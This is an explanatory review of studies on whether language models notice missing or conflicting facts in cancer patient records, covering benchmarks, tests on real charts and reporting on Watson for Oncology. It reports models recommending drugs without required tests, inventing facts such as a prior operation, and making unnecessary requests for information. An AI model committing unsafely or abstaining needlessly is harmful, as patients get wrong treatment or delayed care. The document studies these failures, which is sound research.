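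Under the *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol, if the software repeatedly fails to process a patient's documents, all the values it should have extracted count as missing. A technical fault could therefore look the same in the dataset as a doctor's omission. A decision support system would need to tell them apart, because the remedy for a fault is to run the software again, while an omission requires asking the doctor or examining the patient.

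## Experiments on whether language models notice missing information

Some facts will be missing from a patient's record however well software reads it, and the safety of the software's advice then depends on how it handles the gap. In an invented case, a man's colorectal cancer has spread to his liver, and his oncologist is considering cetuximab, an antibody that blocks the EGFR protein. Berg's drug works because her tumour has an EGFR mutation, but whether cetuximab can work depends on other genes, called RAS. Cetuximab does not help patients whose tumours have a RAS mutation, so doctors test for one first. This man's record contains no RAS result.

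An LLM advising on his treatment would make an unsafe commitment if it recommended cetuximab without a RAS result. If his tumour has the mutation, he would suffer the side effects of a drug that cannot help him. The opposite error is a false stop, in which the LLM withholds its advice or requests another test even though the record contains the RAS result and everything else the choice requires. False stops delay treatment, and doctors may start to ignore software that keeps asking for unnecessary information. Researchers call withholding an answer abstention, which is correct only when the record lacks something the choice requires.

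An experiment has to measure both how often a model fails to ask for missing information and how often it asks when nothing is missing. Suppose 20 of 100 patients lack a RAS result. A program that always asked for more information would handle those 20 correctly but ask unnecessarily for the other 80, yet it would get a perfect score in a study that included only the 20. The request also has to name the right fact, because "more information is needed" does not tell the oncologist to order a RAS test.

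### Questions built from cancer guidelines

The largest test of this kind in oncology is the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on nine LLMs in May 2026 and reported the results in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Of its 2,005 items, 1,586 come from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, and 419 come from published case reports of colorectal cancer. In 348 of the guideline items, a decisive fact is missing and the correct response is to ask for it. In one of the paper's examples, the missing fact is the RAS result needed before choosing an EGFR-targeted drug.

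| Model | Released | Correct on the 348 missing-information items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 24.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | March 2026 | 18.1% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | April 2026 | 16.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 6.9% |

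All nine models failed on 165 of the 348 items (47%). To be correct, a model had to stop and also list the facts in the reference answer, so it could fail without recommending a drug. Seven of the models committed to a next step on only 5.2% to 9.0% of items, so most of their failures were probably requests for the wrong facts, or for too many. If a long list of requests included RAS, an oncologist might still order the right test.

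GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to a next step on 27.0% and 33.0% of items, respectively. Their unsafe commitment rates were 20.6% and 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. The unsafe commitment rate is the total number of two kinds of error divided by all 1,586 guideline items. The errors are acting when the guideline required a stop and choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 158 errors of the first kind and 173 of the second. One answer can contain both errors, so the share of items affected may be somewhat lower than these rates.

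The older Gemini 2.5 Pro made 56 and 48 of these errors. It also stopped to request further evidence 155 times, compared with 4 times for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The newer model is unlikely to have less knowledge of cancer, so the difference seems to be in how readily it answers. A hospital that upgrades its model could therefore get worse handling of incomplete records.

Zhang and colleagues have a label for false stops but do not report how often each model made them, so it is unclear whether the seven cautious models judged the evidence well or were just reluctant to answer. The benchmark favours reluctance because, by the researchers' count, 1,337 of the guideline items (84%) require more information before anyone acts. A program that always stopped would never make an unsafe commitment and would be right to stop 84% of the time.

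That count is doubtful because it includes 920 items in which the guideline permits two or more treatments, and the paper elsewhere describes these items as asking the model to choose between the treatments. If the model was meant to choose, many of the cautious models' requests for more information were false stops. There is some evidence of this in Qwen 3.6-Plus's answers. In 9.1% of items, it mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but did not commit to it in its final answer, often because it asked for more information instead.

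### How far to trust the guideline scores

A program with fixed rules scored the answers. For the missing-information items, it used a dictionary of synonyms to match each requested fact to the reference list. For items where the model should have proceeded, it compared the wording of the model's answer with that of the reference answer and required an overlap of at least 35%. Either method can fail to credit a good answer that is worded unexpectedly.

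Two oncologists checked a sample of 225 items and agreed with the program in 228 of 245 judgements (93%). They could see the program's verdict when they gave their own, and two of the paper's lead authors took part in the adjudication, so the agreement rate may be too high. All the disagreements were about whether an answer was partly or fully correct. That distinction affects the headline scores, which count partly correct answers as failures, although Zhang and colleagues find the pattern reassuring. Of the 845 items in the whole benchmark that no model solved, 481 had nine partly correct answers. Most of those answers had little in common with the reference, and their average content score was 0.09 out of 1. Harsh marking probably explains only a small part of the low scores.

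An LLM, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, also helped write the guideline items. It did five of the eight steps, including working out which facts the decisions for each cancer depend on. Two other oncologists reviewed 80 of the unsolved items without seeing the models' answers. Both judged the reference answer wrong in only 2 items, and both could trace it to the guideline in 76, so outright mistakes are unlikely to explain the results. But only 15 of the 80 were missing-information items, and the oncologists did not judge whether a different request would have been just as good.

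### Lung cancer recommendations with a fact removed

A tumour board could also use an LLM to check an existing recommendation. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer, each with a proposed drug. The software had to label the proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. In 60 cases, the researchers had removed a critical fact, such as the stage, performance status, earlier treatment or confirmation of the biomarker.

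The researchers ran the tests in June and July 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The table shows the results for the 60 cases. The remaining answers in each row were "partially supported" or "unsupported". These answers still warn the reader, but for the wrong reason.

| System | Labelled "insufficient information" (correct) | Labelled "supported" (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 12% | 40% |
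| GPT-4o with retrieved evidence | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved evidence and verification steps | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-4o with an auditing checklist | 58% | 22% |
| Rule-based checker | 87% | 7% |

GPT-4o was no better at noticing missing patient details when it had evidence about the drug, and it approved more of the incomplete cases. Step-by-step instructions made a large difference. The smaller GPT-4o-mini (July 2024 version) identified at most 17% of the incomplete cases under any prompt. Both models were about two years old when tested, so the results are better evidence about the effect of instructions than about what current models can do.

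Ashrafi and colleagues also report the opposite error. When GPT-4o with the checklist labeled information insufficient, the label was right 97% of the time. But it withheld the label "supported" from 25% of the cases where it was correct, compared with 16% for the rule-based checker. In another 60 cases, the drug suited the mutation but the patient was, for example, very frail, so the correct label was "partially supported". GPT-4o never used that label. It approved 31 of those proposals outright and rejected the other 29.

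The rule-based checker, MTB-AuditAgent, does not use an LLM. It extracts certain fields from the case, looks up whether the drug matches the mutation, and applies fixed rules. The rules treat stage, performance status, earlier treatment and biomarker validation as critical, and the researchers removed the same kinds of facts to create the test cases. They also refined the checker after two oncologists reviewed 50 of the cases. Its 87% result therefore shows that the rules work on the gaps they were written for. On real letters, the checker would first have to find the fields among abbreviations and contradictory notes, and it could fail to notice that a decisive fact outside its list was missing.

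The checker also stops wrongly when its own reference data are incomplete. The researchers removed five molecular profiles from its knowledge base and tested it on the 165 affected cases. Accuracy fell to 47.9% because the checker labelled many supported drugs as lacking sufficient information. On the separate decision of whether to refer a case to an oncologist, GPT-4o with the checklist outperformed the checker (F1 of 0.88 versus 0.69).

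Even so, a fixed list of required fields is inexpensive, and a hospital can inspect every rule in it. LLMs can do some of this checking too. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* is a prospective study at a tumour board in which two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, helped verify that doctors' submissions were complete. Board members found factual errors in each model's recommendations for four patients.

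Oncologists may disagree about whether a missing fact matters. In the OpenMTB-Audit study, one of the two oncologists gave all 50 cases the same label as the benchmark. The other agreed on 19 of 20 unsupported proposals but on only 1 of 10 cases with insufficient information, mostly because the molecular result seemed enough to judge the drug without a performance status or treatment history. This oncologist matched the benchmark far less often than GPT-4o with the checklist on those 10 cases, but more often than GPT-4o across all 50. A missing RAS result before cetuximab is a clearer case, since the result determines whether the drug can work at all. Scores on missing information are easiest to interpret when the missing fact is that important.

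### What the query leaves out

Sometimes the chart contains the fact but the software never passes it to the model. In *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025) used past cases from the molecular tumour board in Tübingen, Germany, to test Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023 that could search the medical literature. An automatic query gave the model only the patient's diagnosis and one mutated gene, and asked for the best therapy. A board member then wrote new queries for the same cases.

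| Board members' rating of the answer | Automatic queries | Clinician's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment as the board | 32% | 25% |
| A plausible alternative | 16% | 38% |
| Off-base | 53% | 38% |

The clinician's queries produced fewer useless answers, and the share of cited articles that were relevant rose from 13% to 32%. Exact agreement with the board fell, but the automatic round produced only 40 answers, so two or three of them could account for the drop. The clinician had also seen the first answers before writing the new queries, which may have differed in both wording and content. The comparison suggests that better input helps but cannot show which added facts were responsible.

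In one case, a patient had cancer at the junction of the oesophagus and stomach, with extra copies of the ERBB2 gene, which makes the HER2 protein. The board recommended trastuzumab deruxtecan, partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab, an older HER2 drug. The automatic query mentioned neither the earlier drug nor the laboratory's HER2 score, and it did not prompt the model to ask about them. A model that answered without asking would have had to guess that the patient had already received a HER2 drug.

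### Removing or contradicting one fact

A more direct experiment would change one fact and keep the rest of the case the same. For the man with colorectal cancer, researchers could write one version with a normal RAS result, one with a mutation, one with no result and one with two conflicting reports. The advice should differ between the first two, and the model should ask about RAS in the other two. ODBB and OpenMTB-Audit do not compare the same patient with and without a fact, so a low score may partly reflect a difficult case.

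Tests of whether language models notice missing information are rare. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, found that only 6% of studies systematically removed parts of a prompt, while 49% added misleading or contradictory details. Nearly three quarters of the studies mixed medical fields rather than focusing on one specialty.

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed and reversed individual facts in general medical cases. In some hernia cases, deleting details about the skin moved a model away from skin disease and allergy and back towards the correct diagnosis. Deleting a distracting detail can therefore improve an answer, so a longer cancer record is not always better input, even when everything in it is true.

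Language models also change their answers in response to harmless rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) used 919 exam-style cases and found that changing the patient's gender and harmlessly rewording the case each altered between 14% and 15% of the answers. If deleting the RAS result changed the advice in 15% of cases, that could be ordinary instability. Researchers would need to reword the complete cases as a control before attributing the changes to the missing result.

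Contradictions have had more attention in oncology, though mostly in questions from patients. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models on 585 questions that each contained a false assumption about cancer. No model then available fully corrected more than 30% of them. Its developers chose questions designed to catch models out, so the result overstates how often models would miss false assumptions in ordinary patients' questions. The test also covers only false beliefs about medicine, which a model can correct from general knowledge. If a letter calls Berg EGFR-negative and the laboratory report shows a mutation, a model cannot use that knowledge to tell which is right.

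A model may also fill a gap with an invented fact. In *When AI joins the table*, a test on soft tissue sarcoma cases, one answer recommended postoperative radiotherapy on the false assumption that the patient had already had surgery. This kind of error is harder for a doctor to catch than a request for missing information, because the advice would be reasonable if the assumption were true.

### Newer models

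Tests of more recent models come mainly from outside cancer treatment. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic diagnostic cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for another fact or hand the case to a clinician, and they were not told how much information was missing. Even when shown all the facts, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. In 137 of the 200 versions of the cases, the three models did not all choose the same action.

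When given three quarters of the facts, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, the same share as when given all of them. It may have overlooked the gaps, or it may have judged correctly that the hidden facts did not matter. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody had decided which cases contained enough information for a diagnosis. Yang and Wu also ran GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off, which may have understated its ability.

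Allowing Qwen to ask questions did not improve its decisions overall. Compared with a version that could only answer or abstain, it avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones. When it chose which fact to see next, it then diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly, compared with 38.1% after a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could be due to chance. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), which did not study medicine, likewise warns that training a model to abstain more reliably can reduce how often it answers well-defined questions.

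A result from cancer care is more encouraging. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The models saw only what doctors had known at each point. In the initial work-up, they had to decide which examinations the patient still needed. GPT-5.1, released in 2025, scored 96.7 out of 100 for these decisions. HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 37.3, although the two were almost equally good at picking out the relevant findings in the record.

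GPT-5.1's score is far above any in ODBB, but the tasks differ. The work-up for a single cancer follows a fairly standard list, so a model can do well by knowing the list and checking the chart against it. A broad, open-ended question lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. A detailed, checklist-like prompt raised it, as the checklist did for GPT-4o, but also led to more claims that the record did not support and more violations of safety requirements. A prompt that names every expected item may encourage a model to supply something for each, even those missing from the chart.

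Even when a model identifies the relevant evidence, its advice may not reflect it. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the histories of 40 hospital patients, not limited to cancer, and revealed each record in stages. Models had to judge whether to investigate, treat, wait or stop. Kimi K3 was right 72.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 SOL 63.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 54.0%. Across 12 models, the median F1 was 48% for recognising relevant evidence but only 12% for choosing the next actions. Three doctors who did some of the same tasks beat the models' average on next actions by 19 points, which would put the doctors at only about 30%. Strict marking therefore partly explains the low scores, but it does not explain the gap between doctors and models, because both were marked the same way.

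*PersonaChatBench* (2026) reports a single case of back pain with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. One simulated patient volunteered examination findings, blood results and a scan, while another with the same condition mentioned mainly pain and stiffness. The model scored 90 for covering relevant information with the first patient and 55 with the second. Two conversations are too few to establish a pattern, and the score does not measure whether the diagnosis was right. But the facts were available in both conversations, and the model did not draw out enough of them from the less forthcoming patient to close the gap.

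## Tests of AI systems on real patient charts

In most experiments, an LLM reads a case of a few paragraphs, but in a hospital it would have to work from the patient's chart, which can run to hundreds of documents. The difference matters because the person who writes a short case has already dealt with most of the problems in the data.

Berg's oncologist might present her to the tumour board in one sentence, as a 68-year-old with stage IV, EGFR-mutated lung cancer and an ECOG score of 1, whose tumour grew after a year on a targeted drug and again on chemotherapy. To write that sentence, the oncologist had to open the laboratory's PDF, reject the letter that lists her as EGFR-negative, infer the stage from "multiple liver metastases", work out the order of two treatments and supply the performance status from memory. An LLM given the chart instead of this sentence has to do that work itself.

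Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* that doctors need from five minutes to more than an hour to prepare one case for a tumour board. A clinician at Stanford needed 40 to 60 minutes per patient to establish the facts used to check *VISTA Architect*.

Studies that start from a doctor's summary mainly test medical judgement. Yim and colleagues cite a series of such studies on head and neck cancer, in which newer models often scored about 4.7 out of 5. When they gave models the clinical notes instead, the treatment recommendations were rated much lower, although the cancers and the raters also differed.

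### Notes from five tumour boards

Yim and colleagues collected cases from five sources. For every source except the University of Washington, they asked LLMs to summarise each patient's history for the board. For the Washington, Essen and regional centre cases, they asked the models to predict the board's recommendations.

| Source | Cancers | Cases | Notes given to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
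| Remote molecular tumour board, US | Mixed | 37 | The 30 most recent |
| Regional cancer centre, US | Breast, lung | 154 | The 30 most recent |
| Stanford University | Chest | 50 | Those within a 180-day window |
| University Hospital Essen | Skin | 2,182, of which doctors rated a sample | Those dated before the meeting |
| University of Washington | Lymphoma, prostate | 83 | The most recent, up to 100,000 tokens |

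LLMs process text as tokens, which are words and word fragments, and each model can take in only a limited number at once. Most of the limits in the table exist for this reason, but they can exclude the document that matters. When Berg needs her third treatment, her EGFR report is more than a year old, so a 180-day window would leave it out. The mutation would then appear in the model's input only if a later note repeated the result correctly.

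The study's headline ratings are 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 for summaries and 2.0 to 3.6 for recommendations. The full results range a little more widely, with averages as low as 2.93 for one model's patient descriptions at Essen and 1.90 for another's recommendations at the regional centre.

Oncologists rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's patient descriptions for the remote molecular board higher for factual accuracy (4.32) than for completeness (3.17). Yim and colleagues attribute the low completeness to files that did not fit into the model's input. The hospitals had these files, so the gap arose in the software.

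The low ratings for recommendations are harder to interpret. No model averaged more than 2.27 at the regional centre or in Washington, but raters there judged how well the model's answer matched the board's actual decision, so a reasonable alternative treatment could score badly. Models also tended to propose too much, averaging between 2.3 and 5.1 recommendations per case, while the boards made just under two.

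In one case, the board had recommended an endoscopy of the upper digestive tract and an ultrasound-guided biopsy, but a Gemma model planned treatment for stage IV prostate cancer, including hormone therapy, radiotherapy and bone density checks. Missing history misled the model, whose input contained only one historical report. The plan was plausible for the disease it described, so a reader who did not know the patient would have had little reason to doubt it. Counting the documents before running the model would have revealed the gap.

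Nobody reran such cases with the missing notes restored, so the share of low ratings explained by missing notes is unknown. Yim and colleagues also describe equally serious failures that they do not link to missing notes. In one, the board thought lymphoma unlikely in a patient without symptoms and planned follow-up MRI scans. Gemma instead described a treatment-resistant lymphoma that had spread to the central nervous system and recommended palliative whole-brain radiotherapy.

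### Twenty-five years of myeloma records

Multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow, often requires one treatment after another over many years. Each decision depends on which drugs the patient has already had and how well they worked. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) used the records of 811 patients treated at a Munich university hospital between 2001 and 2026. The records contained 44,962 documents and about 1.3 million laboratory values.

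The researchers wrote 48 question templates at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions, such as whether the patient is taking lenalidomide on a given date, can be answered from one document. Harder ones require combining several documents, for example to list the start date and dose of each bortezomib cycle. The hardest require applying a set of criteria to the whole record, for example to decide whether a patient is eligible for CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells.

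The study included five questions about each of 100 patients. Two oncologists answered each question independently from the chart, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The study excluded 31 of the 500 questions because the experts could not find a clearly supported answer, leaving 469.

Moll and colleagues compared several ways of giving a long record to the same LLM, gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 open-weight model that the hospital could run on its own hardware.

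Retrieval software, such as that used in HARMON-E, searches the record and passes only the best-matching passages to the model. The simple version searches once, while the iterative version rewrites the question as several queries, combines keyword matching with a search by meaning, ranks the results and searches again if they seem insufficient.

Full-context input involves no search. The software pastes in documents and laboratory values, newest first, until the model has no room for more.

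In the agentic method, the model plans its own search by choosing relevant instructions from a library of 41 and writing a list of steps. It then uses search tools and calculators for up to eight rounds, tracking what is still missing. Its answer cites the documents it relies on.

The table shows how often each method's answers agreed with the experts', with partial credit for lists.

| Method | All questions | One document | Several documents or dates | Criteria applied to the record |
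|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% |
| Iterative retrieval | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% |
| Full context | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% |
| Agentic | 79.6% | 86.1% | 79.5% | 65.1% |

The agentic method had almost no advantage over full context on the easiest questions but led by more than nine points on the hardest, where it still disagreed with the experts about a third of the time. It also came first in a smaller test on 20 patients from an American hospital database, with 84.9% agreement.

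Between the shortest third of records and the longest tenth, agreement fell for every method, by 7.1 points for the agentic method, 16.9 for iterative retrieval, 19.6 for full context and 26.5 for simple retrieval. These figures are imprecise because the longest tenth contained only ten patients, but the drop matters because patients with long records are often those whose next treatment is hardest to choose.

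Full context performed worse on the longest records partly because they did not fit in the model's input. These records exceeded about 245,000 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b can take in about 131,000, so the oldest part, almost half of the record, was left out. This limit cannot explain the similar fall in performance for iterative retrieval, which could search the whole record. Longer records also contain more passages that resemble the right one, such as those about earlier courses of the same drug.

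Most of the agentic method's gain came from its library of instructions. Some cover how to handle contradictions, for example by trusting the newest document and by trusting a record of treatment given over a record of treatment planned. Without the library, agreement on the hardest questions fell from 65.1% to 53.3%, slightly below full context. Removing any other single component lowered overall agreement by at most 0.4 points. The instructions added no information to the patients' records, so agreement on these questions was limited partly by how the model read the records.

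Changing the model had a similar effect. With Gemma-4-31B, agreement was 81.3% with full context and 82.4% with iterative retrieval, and the agentic method no longer helped. Across the five models tested, full-context agreement ranged from 68.4% to 81.3% on the same records. Privacy rules kept the strongest commercial models out of the study, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

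### One laboratory test under several names

Before any of these methods could work properly, Moll and colleagues had to clean the laboratory data. Staff had entered test names as free text, under conventions that changed over more than two decades. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, appeared under different abbreviations, and albumin, a blood protein, appeared with and without various suffixes. They mapped 1,054 name variants to 736 standard codes. Almost a third of the codes in their catalogue had at least two names.

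Software can miss results in a complete record when tests are named inconsistently. One question required calculating the patient's International Staging System stage from albumin and another blood protein measured in the previous 90 days. If the latest albumin result is stored under an unfamiliar name, a search will miss it. The software may then report that the stage cannot be determined, or use an older result and calculate the wrong stage.

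The mapping did not convert units, although the software returned the original unit with each value. Stage I requires albumin of at least 3.5 grams per decilitre. A result of 30 grams per litre is only 3.0 grams per decilitre, but a program that compared only the numbers would treat it as meeting the threshold.

Moll and colleagues did not test their system on the unmapped names, so the effect of the mapping on accuracy is unknown. The scores for all the methods come from the same database, whose records had already been partly cleaned. Another hospital would probably need its own list of local abbreviations.

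### Finding a fact and using it

An AI system can answer a question about a long chart incorrectly because its search software never found the relevant document, or because the model received the document but misread it or didn't use it. Better search may solve the first problem but not the second.

To separate these causes, reviewers in the myeloma study examined 96 of the agentic system's answers, 48 that agreed with the experts' answers and 48 that did not. The cited documents fully supported all 48 answers that agreed. Of the 48 that disagreed, 18 had no support. In 15 of these, the search had missed a relevant document in the record. In the other 3, the system had retrieved the document but not used it.

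The reviewers attributed none of the 18 unsupported answers to information missing from the record, although they had that option. This is only weak evidence that the records were complete, because the researchers had already dropped the questions that the experts could not answer.

Of the 48 answers that disagreed with the experts, 26 had full support in their cited sources. Some were probably correct, since the reference answers contained mistakes. But a record can also support a false statement. For example, a system could accurately cite the letter that lists Berg as EGFR-negative, and a doctor who checked only that citation would miss the error.

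Failed searches caused most errors on the easiest questions. On the hardest, the system had more often found the evidence but failed to combine it correctly. A haematologist judged that 33 of the errors could have changed a clinical decision. These errors were about as common on easy questions as on hard ones, affecting about 7% of questions at each level of difficulty.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small prospective study of head and neck cancer, gives a clearer example of models failing to use facts they were given. Its two models read the information doctors had submitted to the board for 17 patients, including stage, imaging and pathology reports, and earlier treatment. The models sometimes overlooked previous radiotherapy even though the documents mentioned it. They also mistook a diagnostic procedure, in which surgeons had only taken samples,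 for an operation that had left some tumour behind.

Even here, the fact may not always have reached the model, because a long set of reports might not have fit within the software's default limit of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words and fewer German ones. The study does not report whether this happened.

VISTA Architect tries to avoid both kinds of failure by organising the record before anyone asks a question. It merges repeated mentions of the same event and dates the event by when it happened, not when it was written down. If a new clinic letter mentions an operation from ten years ago, the operation appears ten years back on the timeline. The system then arranges the events into phases such as diagnosis and successive treatments.

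On a sample of 30 patients, VISTA Architect got 96.9% of tumour board facts right, compared with about 67% for a keyword search that used the same records and models. The search did about as well on facts that can be found in a single passage, such as sex and tumour type. The widest gaps were for facts that require reading the patient's whole history. For previous surgery, the search was right for 36.7% of patients and VISTA Architect for 96.7%. For metastasis, the search was right for at most 53.3% and VISTA Architect for 96.7%.

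This comparison shows that a model can miss a third of the facts in a chart, but it probably overstates the benefit of arranging records by time. The researchers call the comparison coarse and have not tested their system without the timeline. Keyword search is also a weak baseline. In the myeloma study, the gap between simple retrieval and the agentic method was only eight points.

### Errors that remain when the facts are present

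If missing data were the main limit, models should do well once they have every fact they need. The nasopharyngeal cancer study by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the researchers excluded cases in which indispensable evidence was missing or unreadable. They kept incomplete records only where the gap reflected real clinical uncertainty and the question still had an answer they could score.

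The models nevertheless had great difficulty with staging. Across 30 models, scores for the quality of staging decisions ranged from 8.9 to 56.0 out of 100, compared with 56.8 to 94.7 for diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 for identifying and using the relevant evidence in staging but only 54.2 for the decisions themselves. It got 29.4% of the scored staging decisions wrong, and Gemini 3.1 got 27.9% wrong.

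The models' mistakes included misjudging which structures the tumour had invaded, treating unremarkable lymph nodes as cancerous and misapplying the rules that combine T, N and M into an overall stage. Better records would not correct the last of these. The kind of error also varied with the point in care. In follow-up after treatment, the models rarely made a wrong decision (1.0%) but omitted 30.4% of the required decisions.

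Results were similar for breast cancer treatment. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) used 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil, selected because their notes contained enough information to choose a treatment. Medical students, supervised by a physician, turned the notes into structured summaries. The models therefore did not have to deal with missing reports or search at length for information, and some could also look up medical literature. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 59.4% of the available points after deductions for undesirable advice.

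An oncologist then spent almost 16 hours checking ten answers from another of the best systems, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The answers contained 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and left out 12 relevant ones. In 17 other instances, the recommendation was right but the reason given was wrong.

Not all the lost points reflect model errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the tested models, wrote the scoring criteria with access to the clinic's actual decisions, which the tested systems did not see. Those decisions may have depended on the patient's wishes or on what was available locally, and the tested models could not take these factors into account if the summary left them out. The oncologist also counted overconfident statements, a category that includes cases in which the summary lacked important supporting information, so even these carefully selected cases may have had gaps.

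In the head and neck study, the two models named the same first-line treatment as the board for only 35% and 41% of patients, even though they were given a prepared submission. Board members marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Both models ran on an ordinary laptop, and the researchers point out that a patient may have more than one correct treatment. For one patient, gemma-3-12b improved the board's recommendation by pointing out a scan finding that the doctors had overlooked in the submission and nobody had followed up.

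These results suggest that poor data are not the only serious limit. Substantial error remained after researchers had selected adequate records, and changing the model or its instructions improved results on the same charts. Missing data may still matter a great deal, because nearly every study excluded the patients for whom the problem would be worst. Moll and colleagues dropped 6.2% of their questions for lack of a clear answer, and Almeida and colleagues chose only well-documented cases.

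The VISTA Architect study kept patients whose charts were missing information, but its accuracy scores don't reflect those gaps. The system listed performance status as unknown for 29.1% of its 1,180 patients, yet it scored 98.1% on that item because "unknown" counted as correct when the chart didn't record a status. That is a fair way to test how well a system reads charts, but a tumour board would still lack the performance status of more than a quarter of the patients.

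### How far the experts agreed

The reference answers in these studies are uncertain too. The two oncologists who answered each of the 500 myeloma questions agreed directly on only 65.2% of them. Most of the disagreements that the haematologist resolved were harmless, such as different wordings of the same answer, but 12 involved conclusions that would have led to different care.

Moll and colleagues used the haematologist's classification to compare the system's errors with the experts' disagreements. They chose the lowest-scoring of the system's ten runs, in which 115 answers differed at least partly from the reference.

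| Haematologist's judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Error that could change a clinical decision | 33 |
| Error that would not change a decision | 24 |
| Partly correct | 6 |
| Both answers defensible from the record | 39 |
| System right, reference wrong | 11 |
| Technical failure | 2 |

In 50 of the 115 cases, the system's answer was right or defensible. Its actual errors affected 12.2% of the questions, slightly less than the 13.6% on which the experts had disagreed. But these overall rates don't account for severity. Of the system's errors, 58% could have changed a decision, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements.

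The comparison has weaknesses that could bias it in either direction. The haematologist knew that the answers came from the system, and the researchers measured the experts' disagreements before they were resolved. As in the Basel study of scan reports, nobody rechecked the answers where the system and the reference agreed, so more than 11 reference answers may be wrong.

Ratings can be as unreliable as reference answers. At the regional cancer centre in Yim and colleagues' study, oncologists wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. One oncologist described a lung cancer found by biopsy of the right upper lobe. Gemini's summary of the same patient placed the tumour in the left upper lobe, and the oncologist gave it 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Either at least one summary named the wrong side, or the patient had disease on both sides that neither summary explained. More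 than 90% of that centre's overall ratings for patient descriptions were 4 or 5, which makes it hard to tell sound summaries from flawed ones by their ratings.

The experts and the system can also make the same mistake. Moll and colleagues told their oncologists to prefer the most recent document when two conflicted, and gave their system the same rule. If the newest document about Berg were the letter calling her EGFR-negative, the oncologists and the system would both be wrong, and the test would score the system's answer as correct.

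## Evidence from systems in use, failed projects and surveys

Most tests on real charts use past patients, under conditions the researchers choose. A hospital that installs a system also has to connect it to patient records, keep it up to date and persuade doctors to act on its advice. Any of these steps can fail even when the data are good, and in the best-known failures several went wrong at once.

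### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, reported that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctors specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and Watson could search the literature only for supporting articles.

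STAT's reporters observed a session in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers trained Watson on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Watson marks its three categories of treatment in green, orange and red, and the oncologists had to assign these colours with little evidence for such cases. They would use real patients' cases in later sessions to reinforce this training.

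Watson therefore learned which treatments these doctors preferred, not how long patients lived afterwards, so a death missing from the hospital's records would not have affected its training.

In 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer that described unsafe and incorrect cancer treatment recommendations by Watson. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides attributed these errors largely to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says the training relied on the advice of a few specialists instead of guidelines. IBM told Fortune (2018) that this account was neither accurate nor timely, and Fortune noted that no patients had been harmed.

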